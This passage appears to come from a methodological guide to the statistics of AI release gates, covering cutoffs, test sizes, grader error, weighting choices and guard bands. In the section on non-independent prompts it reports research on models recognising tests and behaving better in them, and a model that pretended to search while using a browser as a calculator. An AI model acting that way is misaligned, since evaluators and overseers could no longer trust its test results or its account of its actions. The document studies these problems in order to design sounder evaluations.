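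When each part of a suite has its own cutoff, the decisions are noisiest for parts with few items. With 20 safety items and a cutoff of 95%, a candidate can fail at most one item. A system with a true pass rate of 0.97 meets the cutoff 88% of the time, so two runs give different decisions 21% of the time. A system with a true rate of 0.90, which should fail, meets it 39% of the time. With 100 items, the first system passes 92% of the time and the second 6%, so the added items mainly help reject the system that should fail.

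Extra parts never make a wrong pass more likely, because a candidate that falls short in one part must still pass that part by chance. Drug trials have the same asymmetry when a treatment must improve several outcomes, which *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* calls an "all-or-none" rule. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* notes that such trials need no correction for false successes, but the risk of missing a real effect grows with the number of outcomes. For example, a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two uncorrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of success on both, according to *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*.

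The risks reverse if one success out of several is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration calculates in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of a false success on each of ten independent outcomes has a 22% chance of at least one. A developer who runs several safety suites and reports the best result has the same problem.

### How correlation between the parts changes the result

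The errors in different parts of one candidate's results may be correlated, for instance because the same judge grades them all. With five parts, a 95% chance of passing each one and normally distributed errors, the results are:

| Correlation between the errors | Chance of passing all five | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 9.5% |

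Positive correlation between the parts' errors raises the chance of passing all five, because failures tend to fall in the same runs. But it makes a weighted total noisier, because shared errors add up instead of cancelling. Whatever the dependence, the chance of passing all five parts is at least 75%, because the chance of failing at least one can't exceed the sum of the five 5% chances of failure.

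Across a group of candidates, it also matters how their abilities in the different parts relate. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance between the pass/fail decisions from two equivalent sets of exams, was only 0.47. Raw agreement was about 95% because few students fail, but slightly more than half of those who failed would have passed a second set.

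When students had to pass every exam, the combined decision had a higher kappa than any single exam (0.33 to 0.41). Möltner and colleagues therefore think the common warning about all-must-pass rules, that the least reliable part controls the outcome, needs qualifying. They estimate that the rule failed 82% of the students who lacked the required knowledge. But such students were rare, so only 36% of those who failed lacked it. Allowing two retakes of each exam almost eliminated undeserved failures, but then only 47% of the unqualified students still failed, assuming that nobody learned anything between attempts.

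Their method comes from a dissertation, *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, whose simulations compared several ways of combining test scores. Adding up the scores worked well under almost all conditions. A developer should therefore choose separate cutoffs only when low safety is unacceptable whatever the other scores are, and should expect less stable decisions.

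### A documented gate with five cutoffs

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano reports on a gate for a marketing assistant built from eight AI agents. The gate promotes a build that meets all five cutoffs. It triggers a rollback if any result falls below 70% of its target, for example below 56% where the target is 80%. It holds any other build for engineers to review.

Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate produced 38 decisions: 36 promotions, no holds and two rollbacks. The main suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios during that time, and a few runs used smaller sets of 13, 50 or 83.

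The paper gives the total number of tests in each run, but not how many concerned safety, evidence or context. We can still check which cutoffs the tests could resolve. Assuming independent tests, the table counts a cutoff as resolved if a system whose true score is exactly at the cutoff would match or beat the observed result less than 5% of the time.

| What the gate measures | Cutoff | Results | Resolved? |
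|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | at least 80% | 91.5% to 100% | Yes, except in the two runs with 13 tests |
| Context kept in research conversations | at least 90% | 100% in every run | Only if at least 29 tests measured it |
| Response time, 95th percentile | under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds | Doubtful in the last five runs |
| Safety | at least 95% | 96% to 100% | No |
| Answers that cite evidence | at least 80% | 50% in the first two runs, then 86% to 100% | Not at 86%; at 100%, only with at least 14 tests |

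The safety cutoff is the clearest case. Even if all 133 scenarios in the largest suite had been safety tests, a system with a true rate of exactly 95% would score 97% or more about a fifth of the time. A suite needs about 320 safety tests for a score of 97% to show that the true rate is above 95%.

The safety score was also identical in every run of the same size: 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios, 98% in all four with 88, and 96% in all eight with 106. The same few tests probably failed each time. If so, rerunning the suite would almost never change the safety decision, but choosing other scenarios could, because changing them had already reduced the margin from three points to one.

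Both rollbacks came from the first two runs, where only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. The next run, on a suite of the same size, reached 100%, so the earlier builds probably had a real fault. But the results did not establish that the true rate was below 56%, the cutoff between a hold and a rollback. The later results of 86% could each mean six passes out of seven. If so, one more failure would have turned a promotion into a hold.

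Maiorano also removed cutoffs one at a time to see which of the 38 decisions would change. The gate would have promoted both bad builds without the evidence cutoff, but removing the safety cutoff would have changed nothing. This follows from the results, because evidence was the only measure on which any build failed. Two bad builds with the same fault can't show whether the other four cutoffs are useful.

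The grading may be a bigger problem than the number of tests. An AI judge and two people reviewed 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for reasons such as invented product features, and accepted 13 of the 20 that the gate had failed, mostly for slowness. If these shares held for all answers, the average task success rate would fall from 98% to about 77% by the judge's standard, below the cutoff. The judge is also fallible, and agreed with one person on only 80% of the answers and with the other on only 73%.

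### What a clean result shows

For rare and serious harms, some gates allow no failures. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is a rate that the developer would not accept, Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability. At a harm rate of 1%, it takes 299 prompts to bring that probability below 5%. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined are at least that large. At a harm rate of 0.1%, however, a model would pass a suite of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, 59% of the time.

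A clean result on n prompts also gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the harm rate, at 95% confidence. For zero harms in 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%.

The 5% is not the probability that a system with a clean result is unsafe. To judge that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable harm rate p and an acceptable one of half that size. A clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by the likelihood ratio:

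**likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ**

With p = 1% and 299 clean prompts, the ratio is 0.22. A developer who began with even odds between 1% and 0.5% should now give the higher rate a probability of 18%. The number of prompts grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Unacceptable harm rate | Prompts for false certification below 5% | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds to a tenth |
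|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

How far the odds should fall before release depends on how serious each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur concludes that if a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For those harms, the developer needs other evidence.

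### Whether one failure should be enough to reject

A single harmful answer is sometimes evidence in the candidate's favour. With 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful answers if the true rate were 1% and two or three if it were 0.5%, so seeing only one makes the lower rate more likely. In Kaur's comparison, it cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a seventh of their previous value, but a gate that allows no failures would still reject the candidate.

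Such a gate also fails many acceptable candidates. All three rules below keep false certification at a harm rate of 1% under 5%:

| Failures allowed | Prompts | Passes at a harm rate of 0.5% | Passes at a harm rate of 0.1% | Flip probability at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% | 38% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% | 15% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% | 5% |

If the requirement is a low rate of harm, allowing one or two failures on a larger suite gives much more stable decisions with the same protection. But if the system must be unable to do something, one confirmed failure is enough to show that it doesn't meet the requirement. Kaur also makes this distinction, arguing that a harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the system has the capability, while finding no failures in a test for a rare harm is almost no evidence that it lacks it.

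### When the prompts are not independent

The figures above assume independent prompts. Prompts are correlated if developers write ten variants of each template. If harmful answers on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model from the previous section gives a system with a harm rate of 1% a 12% chance of producing no harmful answers on 300 prompts (30 templates), instead of 5%. Lowering this chance to 5% takes 43 templates, or 430 prompts.

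Sampling several responses to each prompt raises the same problem. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses on 4 of the prompts. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out their share of the 1,640 sampled, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

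Attempts depend on each other most when an expert adapts each attack to the previous answer. A hundred such attempts amount to one trial, and a second trial means starting again with another tester. One trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its failure provides no evidence of safety. To measure the success rate against unsafe systems, the developer has to try the attack on a model known to be capable of the harm.

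A system that recognises tests and behaves better in them could also pass every prompt for that one reason. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Their alternative is to take real conversations with an earlier model and have the candidate model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified the resulting transcripts as tests about as often as it did real conversations.

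Williams and colleagues also show how much weaker the evidence from finding no harm becomes when the search is imperfect. After the release of GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the result rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. If they had searched for one known harm without missing any cases, and found none, the limit would be 0.0004%. Neither limit is low enough to rule out a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss such a failure 90% of the time.

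Large samples don't remove errors caused by the test setup either. For one known misbehaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, mostly because the test environment differed from the real one.

### How one grading error can decide the outcome

In the weighted gate of the running example, a grading error on one safety item moves the score by 0.003, but under a rule that allows no failures, the same error is enough to reject the candidate. If a system never gives a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the system fails a 299-prompt test 26% of the time. If the grader wrongly flags 1%, the system fails 95% of the time.

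Missed harms make the gate easier to pass. If the grader overlooks half of the harmful answers, a system with a harm rate of 1% gets a clean result 22% of the time instead of 5%, and the developer needs 598 prompts to bring that back down to 5%.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate with many vetoes, which an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. A single leak of personal data, forbidden phrase or wrong source blocks the whole version. The gate promotes a version automatically only if every test case passes, and missing results never count as passes. If a system has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent cases, the gate will promote it automatically only 37% of the time. The firm accepts this because its consultants review every version that the gate does not promote.

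The gate also estimates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one. In simulations with 20 to 200 cases, the stricter of two settings promoted 22% to 35% of versions whose pass rates had dropped by five points, and it blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of unchanged versions. With so few cases, the vetoes have to catch the worst failures, so the graders they depend on have to be accurate.

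Zeloni and colleagues do not let an AI judge block a release until they have compared it with human labels on at least 100 cases from the client's own field. They tested two judges on 1,200 answers from a public benchmark for spotting answers that the documents did not support. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4o scored the supported one higher 78% of the time. The cheaper GPT-4.1 nano did so only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although its output was always well formed and its explanations were plausible. GPT-4o's rate varied from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on questions written by experts.

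Correcting for a grader's error rates adjusts an average and can't show whether a particular failure is real, so a person has to read the flagged answer. This takes little time because a good candidate produces few flagged answers, but finding harms the grader missed still requires an audit of passed items. Rerunning the prompt is a poor substitute for reading the answer. If the candidate gives a harmful reply to that prompt one time in ten, a single rerun will produce a harmless reply 90% of the time.

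## Testing the decision against other weights, cutoffs and scoring choices

Redrawing the items or rerunning the candidate does not vary the developer's own choices. In the running example, someone gave safety a weight of 0.3 and set the cutoff at 0.85. A colleague with the same goals might have chosen differently, and resampling cannot show whether that would have changed the decision. To find out, the developer has to vary these choices and recompute the decision, which usually takes little work because it only requires rescoring stored answers.

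### How to run the check

1. List the choices that went into the gate: the weights, the cutoff, the grader, and the rules that turn an answer into a score. Next to each, write the alternatives that a reasonable colleague could defend.
2. Recompute the decision for each alternative, changing one thing at a time, and then for combinations of the changes that move the score most.
3. For every numerical choice, find the smallest change that reverses the decision.
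4. Leave out each part of the suite in turn, then each document or other cluster, and recompute.

Social scientists call this kind of exercise a multiverse analysis. Its value depends on including only choices the developer can defend, as the first step requires. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one model in four ways on the same sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Three of the methods gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, about what guessing would achieve, because it looked for the answer letter at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put one. That result comes from a scoring fault, and a developer who included it in the analysis would conclude that the decision was far more fragile than it is.

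A cutoff can be just as hard to defend. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise an older benchmark in which a cell-counting program passed if its average error was 30 cells or fewer, even though some images contained only nine cells.

The designers of a release gate don't choose every number in it. *EasyFoam* (2026), which tests AI agents that set up fluid simulations, rescored stored results from 226 tasks under nine combinations of tolerances but left physical bounds and the limits stated in the tasks unchanged. If law or contract sets a safety limit in a release gate, that limit should also stay fixed while other settings are varied.

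### Changing the weights in the running example

Moving weight from one part to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between the two pass rates. The decision therefore reverses when

**weight moved = margin ÷ (pass rate of the part that loses weight − pass rate of the part that gains it)**

The candidate passes 94% of safety items and 82% of task items, and its total is 0.018 above the cutoff of 0.85. If honesty keeps its weight of 0.2, moving 0.15 of weight from safety to tasks (0.018 ÷ 0.12) lowers the total to exactly 0.85, and moving any more makes the candidate fail. That shift would raise the weight on tasks from 0.5 to 0.65 and halve the weight on safety from 0.3 to 0.15, which few people would call a small adjustment. Moving weight from honesty to tasks can't reverse the decision, because the total is still 0.856 when honesty has no weight.

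Whatever the weights, the total lies between the lowest and highest pass rates, which are 0.82 and 0.94 here. With a cutoff of 0.80, the release would therefore pass under any weights.

Even when the decision survives, the margin may not:

| Weights for task, safety and honesty | True score | Chance of passing | Flip probability on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the gate's own) | 0.868 | 89% | 20% |
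| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 (every item counts the same) | 0.856 | 68% | 44% |
| One third each (every part counts the same) | 0.880 | 97% | 5% |
| 0.65, 0.15, 0.2 (the reversal point) | 0.850 | about 50% | 50% |

The simple average over items and the simple average over parts are both easy to defend, and the candidate deserves to pass under either. But its flip probability is 44% under one and 5% under the other. The noise and the margin both depend on the weights, so it makes sense to recompute the flip probability along with the decision when the weights change.

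The version from the previous section that gained on tasks (92%) and lost on safety (77%) scores 0.867 under the gate's own weights, almost the same as the original candidate. It looks better than the original if every item counts the same (0.882), but worse if every part counts the same (0.857).

Another approach is to draw many sets of weights at random and count how often the result changes. *BenchScope* (2026) did this 10,000 times for a leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. The top model changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, in 19% when they could vary more, and in 63% when they could be extreme. The share therefore depends as much on the range of weights as on the leaderboard. In the running example, the candidate fails under one eighth of all possible weightings if each is equally likely, but under none that keep every weight within 0.1 of the gate's own.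 Most of the weightings under which it fails give safety almost no weight, so the one eighth is not the probability that the decision is wrong.

A more drastic change is to leave out one part and scale up the other weights. The total is then 0.865 without the honesty items and 0.916 without the task items. Without the safety items it is 0.837, so the candidate would fail. Its pass therefore depends on good safety results making up for weaker results elsewhere, and the developer should check that the weights were meant to allow this.

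*BenchScope* also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. The best set of four benchmarks reproduced the full ranking with a rank correlation of 0.94, the worst with only 0.76. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.)

### Changing how answers become scores

Many items have their own cutoff. For example, a grader might give a piece of work 82%, and a rule decides whether that counts as a pass. This item-level cutoff can affect the total more than the gate's cutoff does, and developers easily forget they chose it.

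In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. An AI judge scored each component from 1 to 5. An agent passed a task if its weighted average reached 85% and no component scored below 3. The researchers then recomputed the results of 19 agents, 1,463 runs in all, with other cutoffs. The last column below counts the agents that would pass a hypothetical release gate that requires passing at least half of the tasks.

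| Score a task needs | Share of all runs that pass | Rank correlation with the order at 85% | Agents that pass at least half of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 54% | 0.97 | 11 |
| 80% | 44% | 0.98 | 7 |
| 85% | 32% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.94 | 0 |
| 95% | 7% | 0.87 | 0 |

The rule's other requirement, a minimum of 3 for each component, had little effect. Dropping it let through only five more runs, and raising it to 4 lowered the pass rate from 32% to 29%. A developer with this result would know to focus on justifying the 85% cutoff.

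The date of grading mattered too, because the judge checks claims against live web pages. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same stored work, its average score had fallen from 69% to 63% after 20 days and to 61% after 30 days, as prices and availability on the web changed.

Other evaluations are much less sensitive. Horstmann and colleagues asked coding agents to build stages of a program that analyses the behaviour of fruit flies. An agent passed a stage if its solution came within a set tolerance of a scientist's. They found the results robust to reasonable changes in the tolerance. Part of this stability may come from stages where agents were far from passing. In one stage, tracking the flies' bodies, no agent passed, and the scores averaged below 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a pass. Halving a tolerance can only turn passes into failures, so a developer who runs this check should report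 what share of the passing solutions would still pass.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) had AI agents design mechanical parts and counted the wrong parts they delivered as finished. Halving every tolerance changed no verdict, because the wrong parts had gross errors such as a missing hole. At a quarter of the original tolerances, failures rose for all three ways of running the agents. The unchanged verdicts at half tolerance are reassuring because tightening the tolerances could have changed them.

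A robustness check is uninformative if the alternative settings could not have changed the result. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) varied a tolerance between 0 and 0.10 in a preplanned check, and the results barely changed. The paper explains that, with five answers per question, the measured quantity could take only a few values, and just 1.9% of the observed increases were small enough for any of the tolerances to matter. Similarly, in a release gate with 20 safety items, cutoffs of 0.91 and 0.94 both require 19 passes, so switching between them cannot change the decision.

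Changing how the scorer determines a model's answers can have a larger effect than any tolerance. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% on multiple-choice questions when the scorer compared the probabilities of the options, and 59.2% when the scorer took the answer from the model's written reply. If a product's users read written replies, only the second method resembles the intended use.

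### Why a stable ranking does not make a stable gate

Most published checks of this kind test whether the order of the models changes. That suits a leaderboard, but a gate compares each score with a fixed cutoff. If a new scoring rule lowers every score by 0.05, the order stays the same, but every candidate that had passed by less than 0.05 now fails. In *EverydayBench*, the order was nearly the same at task cutoffs of 75% and 85%, yet the hypothetical gate would have released 11 agents at 75% and two at 85%.

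*StoreBench* (2026), in which AI agents run an online shop, gives a smaller example. Its total combines business results, reliability and continuity. These are the scores of its three leading agents under three sets of weights:

| Weights | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.748 | 0.720 | 0.689 |
| Business results only | 0.614 | 0.573 | 0.520 |

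The three agents rank in the same order in every row, but the pass decisions change. With a cutoff of 0.65, two agents would pass under the first set of weights, all three under the second and none under the third.

*StoreBench* did not recompute its pass rates for the new weights because it had calibrated its thresholds to the original ones. If the developer took the cutoff from an earlier release's score, they should rescore that release with the new weights too. A candidate that beats the earlier release on every part will then pass under any weights. If the cutoff is a requirement in its own right, it should not change with the weights.

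Changing the weights can also change how strict a fixed cutoff is. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's attempt at a task as 0.8 times its completion plus 0.2 times its recovery from injected faults, multiplied by a safety score, and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. The main experiments injected no faults, which makes the recovery score 1 by definition. An attempt without safety violations therefore needs a completion score of 0.69 to pass. It would need 0.50 if the two weights were equal, and 0.75 if all the weight were on completion. Across this range of weights, the ranking of 14 models by average score kept a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the original. For the ranking by the share of tasks passed in all three attempts, the correlation fell to 0.78 because borderline attempts crossed the fixed cutoff.

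A change in weights can move a single system many places even when the old and new rankings are highly correlated. In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) weights correctness at 0.65 and process quality at 0.35, and calls this a declared policy. Changing both weights to 0.5 gave a ranking of 39 reports that had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original, but one report moved 14 places.

A ranking can also stay stable under artificial noise but change when the scoring criteria change. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement and how widely they are used to evaluate capable models. They recomputed the ranking after adding random noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.20, and its correlation with the original stayed above 0.9 under moderate noise. Leaving out one of the three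 criteria moved benchmarks by 11 to 16 places on average, and moved one benchmark by 82.

For a pass/fail gate, the result depends on how much noise the developer adds. The right amount is the measured standard error, and with that amount the test repeats the earlier calculation of the flip probability.

### How few results carry the decision

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards, ranging from language models to weather-like time series, and applied three tests to each pair of leading models. The model with the better average had to win on more than 60% of the datasets, lead by more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the two models' score differences across datasets, and stay ahead after the removal of a fifth of the datasets, chosen to reduce its lead. Between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one test, depending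 on the leaderboard.

A ranking that fails the test is not necessarily wrong. A model can lose on most datasets because it specialises, and Oh leaves open whether a failed test reflects specialisation or weak evidence. The scoring rule affected the rates here too. On one forecasting benchmark, 62% of pairs were fragile with absolute errors and 75% with squared errors, which give more influence to a few bad forecasts.

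The removal test can also be applied to a gate. Suppose the running example's items come from 100 documents with five items each. Leaving out any one document lowers the total by at most about 0.0015, which isn't enough to change the outcome. But if the developer removes nine honesty documents on which the candidate passed every item, the candidate's honesty rate falls to 0.78 and its total to 0.848, so it fails. Deliberately removing the most favourable documents is a much harsher test than drawing new ones at random. It is mainly useful for identifying documents to reread, in case their items are too easy or have leaked.

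### Reporting the result without picking a favourite

A developer who has computed a dozen versions of the score may be tempted to release on one that passes, which makes a weak candidate more likely to be released. The weaker candidate from earlier, with a true score of 0.84, passes 27% of the time under the gate's own weights. If the developer can switch to equal weights for the three parts after seeing the results, it passes more than half the time. Leaderboards have the same problem, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that private testing and selective disclosure distort them.

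As a safeguard, the developer should fix both the official version of the rule and the list of alternatives before the evaluation, and use the official version as the only basis for the decision. The report should give the result for every listed alternative, including those that reverse the decision, and explain any that the developer added later. *EasyFoam* publishes all nine of its tolerance settings.

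*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how models adapt their tone, offers useful wording for such results. It states that the same four models rank highest under every combined score it tried, but that the order of the first three is an artefact of the weights. A similar statement for the running example would be: "The candidate passes with the official weights and also if all items or all parts count equally, but it fails if more than 0.15 of the weight moves from safety to tasks."

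If a defensible alternative reverses the decision, adding more test items won't settle which to use. A disagreement about weights is about priorities, and the people responsible for the release have to resolve it and record their reasons. For a disagreement about scoring, reading the answers whose scores changed will often show which rule is right.

A developer could instead require a pass under every alternative, but the gate would then have several cutoffs. Requiring the running example to pass with both the official weights and the simple average over items would cut its chance of release from 89% to about two thirds.

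## Setting the cutoff, the number of items and the rules for reruns

The gate described so far passes every candidate with a measured score of 0.85 or more, so a candidate with a true score just below 0.85 passes almost half the time, and one just above it fails almost half the time. Releasing a candidate that should fail can expose users to wrong or harmful answers, while blocking one that should pass delays the release and keeps users on the older version. These errors are rarely equally harmful, so a developer may want to set the cutoff for the measured score above or below 0.85.

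### Guard bands

*Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), deals with the same problem for products such as resistors and ball bearings. The requirement on the true value stays fixed, and the inspector applies a separate limit to the measured value. The interval between the two limits is the guard band.

With no guard band, the producer and the customer share the risk of a wrong decision. Under guarded acceptance, a product has to clear the requirement by the width of the band. Under guarded rejection, it fails only if it misses the requirement by more than that width. For a gate with guarded acceptance,

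**required measured score = cutoff + z × standard error**

where z depends on how often the developer tolerates a false pass. A z of 1.645 limits false passes to 5% for a candidate just below the cutoff, and to less for weaker ones. With the running example's standard error of 0.0147, the required score is 0.874. If the items come in clusters with a design effect of 2.2, it is 0.886.

The candidate with a true score of 0.868 then passes only 34% of the time with independent items, and 21% with clustered ones. The guard band also makes the decision on this candidate less stable, raising the flip probability from 20% to 45%, because the limit is now closer to the candidate's true score. A guard band protects against one kind of error, but it moves the range of scores with unstable decisions and does not narrow it.

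OIML gives an example of how a guard band can lead to good items being rejected. A machine makes resistors, 90% of which meet the specification. After inspection with a narrow guard band, about 99% of the accepted resistors meet it, but 16 of every 100 inspected are rejected, and 7 of those 16 are good.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector has corrected all known systematic errors. A guard band of 0.024 allows for noise, but not for a grader that lowers every good candidate's score by 0.022.

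### The rule that minimises expected cost

The 5% is a convention, and a developer who can compare the costs of the two errors can replace it. Let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false block, and let p be the probability, given the measured score, that the candidate deserves to pass. Releasing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and blocking has an expected cost of p. Releasing is cheaper when

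**p ≥ L ÷ (1 + L)**

If the developer knows nothing else about the candidate, p is Φ(z), where z is the measured margin in standard errors. For the running example this gives:

| Cost of a false pass relative to a false block | Required p | Required score, independent items | Required score, design effect 2.2 | Chance that the 0.868 candidate passes (independent items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.838 | 0.832 | 98% |
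| 1 | 50% | 0.850 | 0.850 | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.862 | 0.868 | 65% |
| 19 | 95% | 0.874 | 0.886 | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.884 | 0.901 | 13% |

So the 5% convention amounts to treating a false pass as 19 times as costly as a false block.

Kaur applies the same rule to safety tests in which no answer was harmful. The developer should release if, after the test, the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. Suppose L is 100, the odds were even before the test, and the acceptable harm rate is half the unacceptable one. A clean result then justifies release if the test has at least 915 prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, or 92,097 for 0.01%. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts would justify release at the 1% rate only if L were below about 14.

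Both versions of the rule depend on what the developer believed before the test. If earlier versions of the candidate averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in their true scores, the candidate needs a measured score of 0.879 instead of 0.874 to have a 95% probability of deserving to pass.

The rule also treats every false pass as equally harmful, whether the true score is 0.849 or 0.80. For a general quality score, it may be more realistic to let the harm from false passes and false fails grow with the true score's distance from the cutoff. With a ratio of 19 and harm proportional to that distance, the required score falls to 0.867, because most false passes would then be close to the cutoff and do little harm. Treating every false pass as equally harmful suits a legal limit better, since exceeding the limit slightly is still a violation.

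### Who should carry the burden of doubt

A strict band requires the developer to show that the candidate is good enough. The main argument for it is that the developer chooses the evaluation and gains from the release, while other people bear much of the harm from a mistake. A strict band also gives the developer a reason to measure precisely. Cutting the suite to 100 items would raise the required score from 0.874 to 0.904. Under an equally wide lenient band, the same cut would lower it from 0.826 to 0.796, so a less precise evaluation would make release easier.

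The case for leniency is strongest when failing has serious consequences. OIML gives the example of speeding tickets. With a radar whose standard error is 2% and a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that the driver broke the limit. An automatic rollback of a working product is a similar case, as is a regulator's fine based on a test result. A strict band can also harm users if it blocks a candidate that fixes a known security hole in the version it would replace.

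A developer can use both kinds of band, requiring a new release to clear the cutoff by a margin but keeping a version already in use until a test clearly shows it is below the cutoff. For dangerous capabilities, where a high score is bad, a strict band lies below the threshold, so a model that scores slightly below the threshold still gets the stronger safeguards.

OIML describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. It also notes that, for a given measurement, reducing the risk of a wrong pass increases the risk of a wrong fail, and vice versa. Only a more precise measurement reduces both.

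### How many items the gate needs

The developer has to choose a true score at which the candidate should usually pass, and how often. Then

**items needed = current items × [(z₁ + z₂) × current standard error ÷ margin]²**

where z₁ is 1.645 for 5% false passes and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing a good candidate. For the candidate in the running example, this is 500 × (2.487 × 0.0147 ÷ 0.018)², or about 2,060 items. The required score would then be 0.862. A design effect of 2.2 raises the number to about 4,500.

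| True score that should pass 80% of the time | Independent items | Items with a design effect of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 6,700 | 14,700 |
| 0.868 | 2,060 | 4,500 |
| 0.88 | 740 | 1,600 |
| 0.90 | 270 | 590 |

These figures keep the variance per item constant, although it would be slightly lower at 0.90. The existing 500 items are therefore enough for a candidate at 0.90 if the items are independent. A developer who can't use thousands of items can still use a strict gate, but has to aim for a better model.

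Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models on the same items, with the variance of the paired difference in place of a single score's variance. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three points 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions. Sampling several answers per question can help a lot when the models answer inconsistently. In another example, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

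New items should go where they reduce the variance most. The best number of items for each part of the suite is proportional to its weight times √(S(1 − S)), where S is its pass rate. For 500 items in the running example, this gives 293 task, 108 safety and 99 honesty items, so the existing split of 300, 100 and 100 is nearly ideal.

### Items, answers, labels or documents

Repeated answers are cheap, but they can't replace new items. If variation in the answers causes half the variance in the running example, unlimited answers to the same 500 items would raise the candidate's chance of passing the strict gate from 34% to only 53%. The most economical number of answers per item is

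**√(cost of a new item ÷ cost of an answer × answer variance ÷ item variance)**

When the variance between items equals the variance between repeated answers to the same item, one answer per item is best if an item costs no more than an answer. Five answers per item are best if writing and checking an item costs 25 times as much as an answer. The best number is lower for long agent tasks because each attempt is expensive.

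Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart on a fixed set of tasks. With the median standard deviation they observed between runs, 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference requires 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point difference requires 36. With the lowest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points, 8 runs of each agent are enough to detect a one-point difference. These run counts suit a regression test on known tasks.

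When several items share a document, the same reasoning gives the best number of questions per document:

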